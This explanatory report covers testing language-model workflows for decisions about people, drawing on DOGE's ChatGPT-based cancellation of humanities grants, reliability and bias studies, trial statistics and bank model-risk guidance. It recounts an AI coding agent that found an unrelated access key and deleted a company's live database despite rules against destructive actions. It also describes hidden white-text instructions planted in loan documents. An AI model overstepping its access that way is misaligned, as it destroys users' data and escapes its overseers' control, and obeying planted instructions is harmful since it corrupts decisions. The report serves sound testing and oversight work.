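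President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding programmes connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff began the process by rating the connection of each grant made since January 2021 to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience running grant programmes or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

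Fox then looked for more grants to terminate among those that the NEH's staff had rated "not applicable". He sent ChatGPT short grant descriptions from a spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or the experts' assessments.

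Almost any humanities project can be said to "relate at all" to diversity or inclusion. Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, and for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the ground that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion. The 120-character limit left room for about 20 words, too few to weigh a project's purpose or explain a doubtful case.

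Lavingia had also left DEI undefined, but his tool flagged very few contracts for it, probably because the first pages of a contract rarely mention DEI. A vague instruction can thus produce too many flags or too few, depending on the documents and the rest of the prompt, and the only way to find out which is to try it on real cases.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted to hear and supplied reasons to match. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a neutral question. The low threshold and the missing definition could by themselves explain many of the odd answers.

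It is also unclear how many grants DOGE cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. According to McMahon, DOGE terminated 1,057 grants solely because this process had marked them as related to DEI. But Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman at the time, testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel while sparing only about 40 from the Biden years. For many of the grants, the answers may have given Fox and Cavanaugh a reason for cancellations they would have made anyway. If so, a more accurate tool would have saved few of those grants.

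### Who chose and who signed

By law, the NEH's chair has authority over its grants. McDonald received lists that gave a "DEI rationale" for each grant, and nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some of the rationales made no sense.

In an e-mail to Fox on 1 April, McDonald objected that there was "no justification" for cancelling funding where the rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. On 31 March, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

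Fox sent the termination letters from an account outside the NEH. They ended with McDonald's typed signature, which McDonald said he had not typed. According to the letters, the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda, and "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notice. The version McMahon quotes mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so its readers could not have known what to dispute.

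In this case the two people with the power to change the output did not question it, and the one person who did question it lacked that power. An organisation chart would have shown McDonald as the accountable official, with legal authority over every grant. His signature was misleading enough that the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* says he cancelled the grants on information from subordinates. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon rejected this because it contradicted McDonald's own e-mail and because McDonald couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't.

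The people who lost the grants had made plans around them. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, says the NEH required her to take a year's leave to write the book it was funding. DOGE terminated her $60,000 grant four weeks before it was due to start.

### How the use of ChatGPT came to light

In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations before having the details of how DOGE had used ChatGPT. The government then gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. They contained no selection criteria and no sign of ChatGPT. In December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to search for more. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 and withheld 96 others, which the court then ordered it to hand over, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

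Those documents and the testimony revealed the keyword searches, the prompt and the reasons it generated. National associations with lawyers, and a judge willing to threaten sanctions, forced the government to disclose them. A scholar with one cancelled stipend could hardly have done so.

### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant-holders on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because DOGE had targeted grants for the viewpoints it thought they expressed. They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because, as the Clearinghouse summarises it, DOGE had classified projects by characteristics such as race, sex and religion without a legitimate reason. They also exceeded DOGE's legal powers (*ultra vires*) because Congress had given it no authority over NEH grants.

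The government argued that there was no constitutional problem because ChatGPT, not the government, had done any classifying by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the answers. ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", not a separate actor.

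Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", which suggests that a person considered them before acting. But McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had carried out "any meaningful review" of whether a rationale made sense. The government could not name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Fox also defended some of the answers under oath, agreeing that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI".

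The lack of review mattered because it helped to show whose reasons were behind the terminations. McMahon did not hold that the government had a duty to review AI output or to test a prompt before using it. Thorough testing would not have made the terminations lawful, because even with a prompt that identified DEI projects perfectly, DOGE would still have been penalising people for their views and would still have lacked authority over the grants. Congress had also told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, so a more accurate tool would have been better at finding the kind of grants the law favours.

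The grant-holders also made a claim closer to the question of testing, that the decisions were "arbitrary and capricious". US law allows courts to set aside agency decisions on that ground, for instance because the agency ignored relevant facts or gave no satisfactory explanation. A decision based on a one-line answer about a summary seems open to that challenge. McMahon did not decide the claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear it and because winning it would have gained the grant-holders nothing more. The ruling is therefore strong evidence of what happened at the NEH, but it gives little guidance on how much testing the law requires. A borrower also could not use its First Amendment reasoning against a private lender, since the amendment restricts only government. A later section covers the rules that determine who must answer for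 a wrong decision in other settings.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed to the Second Circuit Court of Appeals on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. The appeal could change the legal result but is less likely to change the account of what Fox typed into ChatGPT, which the government admitted.

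### Comparing the two cases

These cases are poor evidence of how often in-house workflows fail. One became public through a leak and the other through a lawsuit, and a careful workflow would probably have led to neither. Both were politically contested attempts to cut spending, made by the same organisation in the same few weeks. Their users were looking for things to cancel, whereas a lender loses business if it refuses too many good customers. The evidence is also uneven. The NEH account rests on sworn testimony and internal documents, while the VA account covers the prompt in detail but has little on what staff did with the results.

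The cases are more useful for showing where a workflow can fail, because each step can be examined separately. The table traces each case from purpose to remedy.

| Stage | VA contracts | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find contracts to cancel, under a 30-day order | Find more grants to terminate, on grounds the court held unconstitutional |
| Input | The first 10,000 characters of each contract | A short description, without the application |
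| Criteria | Terms such as "core medical/benefits" left undefined | "DEI" left undefined, with any connection enough for a "Yes" |
| Testing | Known corrections only made the tool flag more | Fox used the prompt without knowing how ChatGPT understood "DEI" |
| Review | The department says staff reviewed decisions several times, but has published no proof | The court found no meaningful review by Fox or Cavanaugh, who rejected McDonald's objections |
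| Authority | Many staff could not see who made the final decisions | DOGE decided without legal power, and the letters carried McDonald's name |
| Record | Lavingia published the code, but the department has not published its reasons for cancelling particular contracts | The government's first 27 documents left out the criteria and the use of ChatGPT |
| Remedy | Some contractors turned to Lavingia, who had no power over the decisions | The court ordered the grants restored 13 months later, and the government appealed |

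## How much does a successful trial prove?

The analyst at the lender seems to have done more testing than either DOGE employee. The hardship workflow got all 30 past cases right, and a manager who saw that result might well approve it. The trial shows that the workflow isn't wrong most of the time. But a workflow that got 5% of requests wrong, affecting 100 borrowers a month, would still get all 30 cases right about one time in five. Even that estimate assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the trial.

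### Why a workflow can pass a trial and fail in use

Small error rates add up over a workflow's steps, as they do over the cells of a spreadsheet. If five steps are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the workflow gives a right answer only about 90% of the time. An analyst who tests each step separately will see five good scores and may not multiply them. But if the same blurred payslips cause errors at every step, those errors occur in the same requests and affect fewer borrowers.

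Builders also tend to test on complete files. In use, some attachments won't open, some account look-ups return nothing, and some long files lose their last pages, as the VA's contracts did. AI agents seem to cope well with some of these faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models did nearly as well when each call to a tool had a 20% chance of a fault. But about nine in ten of those faults produced an error message, as time-outs and refused connections do. A letter missing its last page produces no message, so the lender needs ordinary code that compares the number of pages received with the number passed on.

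A trial can also fail to expose vague criteria. If the 30 cases all involve people who have plainly lost a job or plainly haven't, the trial won't show how the workflow applies "temporary loss of income" to a self-employed decorator who has had a bad winter. The lender's officers may disagree about the decorator too, in which case the lender needs to clarify the policy before fixing the prompt.

A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so that the workflow behaves differently even though the lender has changed nothing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for describing and testing financial agents, treats a test result as evidence about one configuration, meaning a particular model version with particular tools, access rights and surroundings. A material change to any of these can invalidate the old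 result or narrow what it covers.

Some applicants will try to influence the outcome. A language model receives its instructions and the borrower's documents as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. A borrower, or a firm that fills in forms for borrowers, could add a line in white type on a white page telling the model to treat the income as verified. Past cases are unlikely to contain such a line, because the people who wrote them expected a human reader. An average error rate is also a poor measure of this risk, since anyone who finds a trick that works will use it again and tell others. Hsu and colleagues therefore include hidden instructions in outside material among the situations testers should deliberately create, along with conflicting instructions, outdated data and attempts to make an agent do something prohibited.

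### The PocketOS deletion

A trial can't show what a system could do but hasn't yet done. For example, on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it had a login problem. It then searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file.

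PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains, but the key also had authority over everything else in the company's account at Railway, the firm that hosted its data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds, which erased the live data and the backups that Crane could reach. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. PocketOS got its data back two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

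Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be restricted at all. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Neither disputes that a deletion made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, while one sent by a program took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee pointed out that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs.

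The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user requested them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible confession on request. The deletion is better evidence, and it shows that an instruction in a prompt doesn't block the action it prohibits. A key that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent had inferred about the task.

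PocketOS could have used the key for domains any number of times without learning what else the key could do. The lender could make the same mistake at step three, which only needs to read balances. If the analyst set up that step with a personal login that can also change accounts, the workflow could process thousands of requests before anyone noticed. Someone has to read the login's list of permissions to find the problem, because it won't show up in the workflow's answers.

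### Does the same case get the same answer twice?

The analyst ran each of the 30 cases once. A language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so a second run can give a different result. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and turning it down to zero helps, but less than many builders assume. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as graders of other models' answers. At the higher temperature, they reversed their verdicts in 13.3% and 13.9% of repeats, and at zero in 2.8% and 7.9%. The remaining differences probably come from tiny variations in how the supplier's computers do arithmetic when they handle many requests together. Ambiguous instructions and errors in connected tools, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists as causes, add further variation.

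Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that, given the same question and policy each time, approves a customer's refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. They score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and the refund agent scores 0.04.

A simpler measure is the share of tasks that an agent gets right every time over several runs. In an early result cited by *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single run but only 25% on every one of eight runs. Newer models do better, though a gap remains. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran 18 models on each task 20 times. They checked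 the records that the agent left behind, so an agent couldn't pass just by reporting success. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models, succeeded on 66.5% of runs but got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. Many failed runs ended normally after the software accepted the agent's changes, so a log of error messages would have missed them.

*BizAgentBench* (2026) also checks whether the agent followed the required process and left protected things alone. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the lender's problem. Its 75 tasks include using a handbook of 1,290 documents to decide whether a health insurer should approve a treatment. It ran each of 30 combinations of model and software three times.

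Such tasks are hard for people too, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

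| Study | Work tested | Model | Right on one run | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Customer service and staff support | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| *BizAgentBench* | Business tasks | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (3 runs) |
| Chen and colleagues | Health insurance approvals and care management | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% (3 runs) |
| Kelly and colleagues | Easy questions | Five best models | 96–98% | 86% (repeats and variants) |

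None of these percentages is an estimate of the lender's error rate. Researchers choose tasks that separate good models from bad ones, and Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong. The lender's workflow also follows five fixed steps, which leaves less room for error than letting an agent choose its own. The exam's results on pictures do carry over to hardship requests, because these can include photographed payslips. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

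The distribution of failures matters more to the lender than their number. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of success on every run, it would get a task right 20 times in a row about three times in 10,000. It did so on nearly half the tasks, so it handles some tasks dependably and repeatedly fails others. The best agent in the study by Chen and colleagues was consistent on one kind of work but not on another. On the insurer's approval reviews, it succeeded on 41.3% of single runs and got 40.0% of the tasks right all three times, so it nearly always failed the same ones. On care management, which involves contacting patients and writing care plans, the figures were 24.0% and 4.0%.

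An agent that always fails the same cases is easier to manage than an erratic one, because a test that includes one of those cases will reveal the failure and the lender can then send similar requests to an officer. An erratic agent may correctly approve a borrower in the trial and refuse an identical one a week later. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, so someone who saw only the first run would have thought the task nearly solved.

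Repeating a case also can't replace trying new ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested ten versions of each task type, with different details, instead of rerunning the same one. An agent with an average success rate of 78.7% got all ten versions right for only 40.6% of the task types.

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. A model that never made a mistake would be consistent, and the best model in Kelly and colleagues' exam reached 92.4% on the stricter measure. Until models get much closer to making no mistakes, the lender has to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

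The lender also cannot rely on the model's confidence ratings to identify doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after customer-service tasks. Most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, though two versions of Claude Opus did modestly better.

A more dependable remedy is to have fixed rules, not the language model, make the decision where the policy allows it. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) submitted each student's case to several advice systems ten times. The systems that left the choice to a language model could change their recommendation between runs, while two designs built on fixed rules could not. At the lender, the model could extract the income and the reason for hardship, and ordinary code could apply the thresholds. The same facts would then always lead to the same decision.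 However, the model might still extract different facts from the same letter, and an error in a rule would affect every case the rule applied to.

### Do language models treat applicants equally?

Borrowers in identical circumstances may also get different answers because of their apparent race or sex. Experimenters test for this by changing only a detail that signals race or sex in an application and comparing the results.

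In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested models from three leading firms on data from real mortgage applications. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, especially when the credit score was low or the loan was risky. Adding an instruction to make unbiased decisions closed the gap in approvals but only reduced the gap in interest rates.

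For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

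The lender can't infer much about its own workflow from either result. The models are old, the tasks differ, and the two results don't fit a simple pattern in which every disadvantaged group loses. But the experiments show that a few words in a prompt can create or remove a gap, so the lender has to test the prompt it uses.

Testing whether a name affects decisions is easy because nobody needs to know the right decision. The analyst takes several hundred real requests, copies each one with a different name, and runs both versions. The workflow may give different answers to identical requests, so the analyst should also run identical copies to see whether changing the name alters more decisions than chance does. Detecting a small gap requires many pairs. For example, if changing the name alters 4% of decisions, with 3% going against one group and 1% in its favour, the lender would need about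 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Swapping names can miss other kinds of unequal treatment, such as worse decisions for borrowers with irregular wages or poor written English. When Rabanser and colleagues rewrote instructions the way people type them, with abbreviations, fragments and spelling mistakes, some models lost a good deal of accuracy on open-ended tasks while others lost hardly any. To find such problems, the lender has to know the correct decisions and compare error rates between groups, which takes far more cases than swapping names.

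### How many cases does a trial need?

Suppose a workflow gets a proportion *p* of requests wrong. If the test cases are independent and representative, the chance that *n* of them contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial is the one at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

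Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than one trial in twenty would come out clean. That is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is lower than the bound. The table applies the formula to the lender's 2,000 requests a month.

| Cases with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
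| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |

The analyst's trial is therefore compatible with up to about 190 wrong decisions a month. A workflow with five independent steps, each correct 98% of the time, would make close to that many and would still pass a 30-case trial about one time in twenty. The actual number may be far lower, even zero, but the trial can't distinguish a very good workflow from one that makes the wrong decision for a tenth of borrowers.

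A larger trial will probably turn up some errors, and the calculation then gives a range. If the workflow gets six of 300 cases wrong, the best estimate of its error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. A trial of this size would produce six or more errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and six or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. For the lender, the interval means between 15 and 86 wrong decisions a month.

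The analyst should fix the number of cases and the acceptable number of errors before starting. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, the lender needs 299 cases with no errors or 473 with one. An analyst who finds one error in 299 cases and explains it away has not met either condition.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of decision. Suppose the workflow refuses 60 of the 300 test cases, and all 60 refusals are correct. The bound on the error rate for refusals alone is 4.9%, because the trial included only 60 of them. A wrong refusal also probably harms a borrower more than a wrong approval does. Counting every mistake equally would let hundreds of trivial successes outweigh a serious failure. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues keep their measures separate and withhold approval from any agent that fails a minimum safety standard, however good its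 average.

Small groups are even harder to test. If 3% of applicants are seasonal workers, a random sample of 300 will contain about nine of them. Even if all nine decisions are correct, the upper bound on the group's error rate is 28%. The lender receives about 60 requests a month from this group, so the workflow could be getting 17 of them wrong each month. A random sample would need 10,000 cases to include 300 seasonal workers. It's much easier to pick extra cases from the group, for instance from the last five months of requests, and report the group's result separately. If the lender also wants an overall rate, it must give those extra cases less weight, or seasonal workers will count for far more than 3%.

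### When the formula misleads

The formula accounts only for chance variation in which cases are drawn, not for cases that had no chance of being drawn. The analyst chose the 30 cases, perhaps because the files were complete and the decisions clear, and increasing *n* does not correct for that. A random sample of all recent requests is better, provided that it includes those that officers found messy or that borrowers abandoned. Even then, requests from a quiet summer may not resemble those that arrive after a local factory closes.

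Cases also stop being a fair test once the analyst has used them to improve the prompt. Suppose the analyst tries ten versions, each with a true error rate of 10%, and keeps any that gets all 30 cases right. Each version has about a 4% chance of doing so. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one of the ten would succeed. The analyst can avoid this problem by setting some cases aside at the beginning and running them only once, when the prompt is finished.

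The answers used to score a trial may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known test, because other researchers had found faulty answers or ambiguous specifications in the other 24. Accuracy improved without those tasks. The lender should be suspicious of its own archive too, because it includes officers' past mistakes. A safer method is to have two experienced officers decide each test case separately, without seeing the workflow's answer or the original decision, and to ask a third when they differ. How often the first two differ also limits the accuracy the lender can claim. If they disagree on 8% of cases, the lender can't sensibly claim that the workflow is 99% accurate.

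Errors may also come in groups. If 30 borrowers worked for the same employer and the workflow can't read that employer's payslips, this one fault will produce 30 errors in a test that includes those borrowers and none in a test that doesn't. A common approximation adjusts for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* measures how closely outcomes within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 300 cases, 30 from each of ten employers, and a modest *r* of 0.1, the lender has the equivalent of about 77 independent cases. A test with no errors would then support an upper bound of 3.8% on the error rate, rather than the 1% given by the simple formula.

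For the same reason, running 30 cases ten times each is not equivalent to a 300-case trial. The repeats show how consistent the workflow is, but they cover only 30 borrowers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task, so the lender will usually learn more from a new case than from another run of an old one. Running every case a few times, and borderline cases more often, would test both consistency and performance across borrowers.

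Finally, the bound applies only to the version the analyst tested. After the supplier changes the model, the lender has to run the test again and may misread a small difference in the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts by AI agents to fix software. An agent's score on a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pass. If the lender's workflow scores 97% before an update and 95% after it, chance alone might explain the drop. Running each version several times on the same cases would give a clearer answer, and the cases whose results changed are worth reading regardless.

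### Running the workflow silently beside the officers

An error rate of 2% should be compared with the officers' own. Officers get tired, misread payslips and interpret the policy differently, and borrowers with obvious cases wait while the officers work through the pile. If the officers wrongly decide 4% of requests, refusing to use the workflow until it is perfect would leave borrowers worse off. But the lender probably hasn't measured the officers' error rate.

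It can measure both at once by running the workflow silently. For a month or more, every live request goes through the workflow, which stores its decision where the officers can't see it. The officers decide as usual, and only their decisions take effect. The workflow sends no letters, and its login can read accounts but not change them. Since the requests are live, they include the unreadable attachments and half-finished forms that a tidy set of past cases leaves out. The period should include a month-end and, if hardship is seasonal, more than one season.

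At the end of the trial, a panel of experienced staff reads the cases on which the workflow and the officers disagreed, without knowing which decision was the workflow's. Suppose they disagreed on 30 of 300 cases, and the panel sided with the officers on 18 and with the workflow on 12. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time, so the lender has no good evidence of a difference. A split of 22 to 8 would be good evidence that the officers do better, because one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The cases on which they agreed don't affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong.

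Mistakes that officers and the workflow both make count toward the workflow's error rate, but comparing their decisions doesn't reveal them. Such mistakes may occur if the workflow learned the policy from past decisions, or if the policy is unclear. The panel therefore also has to read a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Suppose that in one month officers and the workflow disagree on 120 of 2,000 requests, and the panel finds that the workflow was wrong in 40 of them. The panel also reads 200 of the 1,880 agreed cases and finds no errors. By the rule of three (3/200), up to 1.5% of the agreed cases, or 28 requests, could still be wrong. The workflow therefore made at least 40 errors that month and probably no more than 68, which is between 2.0% and 3.4% of requests. At 15 minutes a file, one person would need 80 hours to read the 320 cases.

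The lender should also compare the kinds of mistakes, because two processes with the same error rate can carry different risks. Ten officers who each misunderstand a different rule harm a few scattered borrowers, and a colleague may correct their mistakes. A workflow that applies one rule wrongly does so for every borrower the rule covers until somebody notices.

Silent running shows what the workflow would have decided, but not how officers will behave once they can see its answers or how borrowers will respond to its letters. Applicants also won't try to trick software they don't yet know exists, so the lender has to create those cases itself.

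### Can another model mark the answers?

Eighty hours of reading is a lot for a small lender, which could save time by having a second language model grade the workflow's decisions. Researchers also use AI graders. Chen and colleagues pass an attempt only if it satisfies a set of fixed checks and a majority vote by an AI grader. Rabanser and colleagues used an AI grader for their safety results and list that as a limitation of their study.

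A grader needs to be tested against human judgement, and the usual measure, the rate of agreement, is a poor one. If 2% of the workflow's decisions are wrong, a grader that approves everything agrees with the human panel 98% of the time but catches none of the errors. The lender needs to know both the share of wrong decisions that the grader catches and the share of correct decisions that it flags.

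Wrong decisions are rare, so a random sample won't contain enough of them to measure the share that the grader catches. The analyst can create more by introducing known errors into correct cases, such as treating a weekly wage as a monthly one. If the grader catches 40 of 50, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. Invented errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the analyst should also include every real error the panel has found. The grader should not see the panel's verdict or the workflow's explanation of its decision, which may sound persuasive even when the decision is wrong.

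With both figures, the lender can correct the grader's count. Let *f* be the share of decisions that it flags, *d* the share of wrong decisions that it catches, and *a* the share of correct decisions that it flags by mistake. The estimated error rate is

(*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

If the grader flags 5% of decisions, catches 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 3% of the correct ones, the estimated error rate is 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%. If the false-alarm rate, *a*, is actually 4%, the estimate falls to 1.3%, so the lender needs a good-sized sample of human-reviewed decisions to measure *a* as well.

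The reversals found in *The Coin Flip Judge?* are a reason to have the grader mark each case several times and take the majority. Voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. If the grader runs on the same model as the workflow, it may well misread a payslip in the same way. Using a different supplier's model reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, so the panel still has to read some of the cases that both models passed.

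## What does bank model risk management require?

A model validator at a bank would recognise most of these tests. Banks use quantitative models to decide whom to lend to, how much capital to hold and what a trading position is worth, and model risk management is the practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring those models. US regulators issued joint guidance on this practice in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. Because both versions are guidance, they are not strictly binding. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover the hardship workflow. Most of its steps would still work for that workflow, so suppose that the lender is a US bank with $40 billion in assets and applies the guidance to it anyway.

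### Why banks treat models as a risk

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. Over this period, banks used models for more of their work, partly because new capital rules encouraged it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that before the 2008 financial crisis banks relied on models that underestimated how many losses would occur together, and that nobody independent had challenged those models enough. The article presents the 2011 guidance as the response, but the regulators themselves referred only to "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years".

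The 2011 guidance is called SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2011-12 at the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. When it came out, Mark Levonian, a senior OCC economist, said that "model risk should be treated like other risks" (OCC, 2011). A bank that takes credit risk seriously measures it, sets limits and gives someone the power to enforce them, and Levonian wanted banks to do the same with model risk.

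The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes two main ways that models cause harm. A model may contain an error, as when the hardship workflow misreads a weekly wage, or people may misuse a sound model, as when officers let a summarising tool refuse requests. The guidance also warns that users seldom challenge a result that benefits them, and may believe a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. Nine months after its publication, JPMorgan's traders adopted the spreadsheet that halved their reported risk.

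### What counts as a model

In 2011 the regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The inputs could be expert opinion, provided the output was a number. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), the three agencies narrowed this to a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" and dropped mathematical theory from the list. They also excluded simple arithmetic, including in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

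If the lender moved the hardship workflow's policy step into ordinary code to make decisions more consistent, the exclusion of fixed rules would mean that the code did not count as a model, even though it would decide who gets relief. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC said that qualitative approaches outside their definition should still go through a rigorous control process. The 2026 text leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

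### How much checking a model deserves

The agencies don't expect a bank to examine every model equally hard. The 2026 text uses four terms to sort them:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.
- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
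- Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks higher than one that doesn't.
- Materiality is exposure and purpose taken together.

A bank then judges a model's overall risk by considering its inherent risk in light of its materiality. The agencies give no formula for doing this. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may be enough to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

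The hardship workflow has plenty of inherent risk because it chains five steps, reads photographed payslips and applies vague policy terms. But its exposure looks small. If the average balance is $10,000, 2,000 requests a month involve about $240 million of loans a year, or 0.6% of the bank's assets. Hardship relief isn't a regulatory calculation, and it plays a minor part in managing the bank's risks. The bank could in good faith call the workflow immaterial, even though it handles 24,000 requests a year.

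This happens because the guidance is about harm to banks. The 2026 text defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The word "financial" is new, but the examples in the 2011 definition, such as losses, poor business decisions and a damaged reputation, were also harms to the bank. A borrower's loss of a home after a wrong refusal counts only if the bank is harmed too. An organisation that uses this method for decisions about people would have to add those people's losses to the exposure.

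Banks should also consider models together, since several may share the same data or assumptions. If the lender runs ten workflows on one language model, a single update by the supplier could change all ten at once.

### Effective challenge

In 2011 the regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Their 2026 guidance has nearly the same list: expertise, independence and organisational standing. At the lender, an officer from the hardship team would know the policy well but might earn a bonus for clearing the backlog. A junior programmer from another department would have no such stake, but a manager could ignore the programmer's objections.

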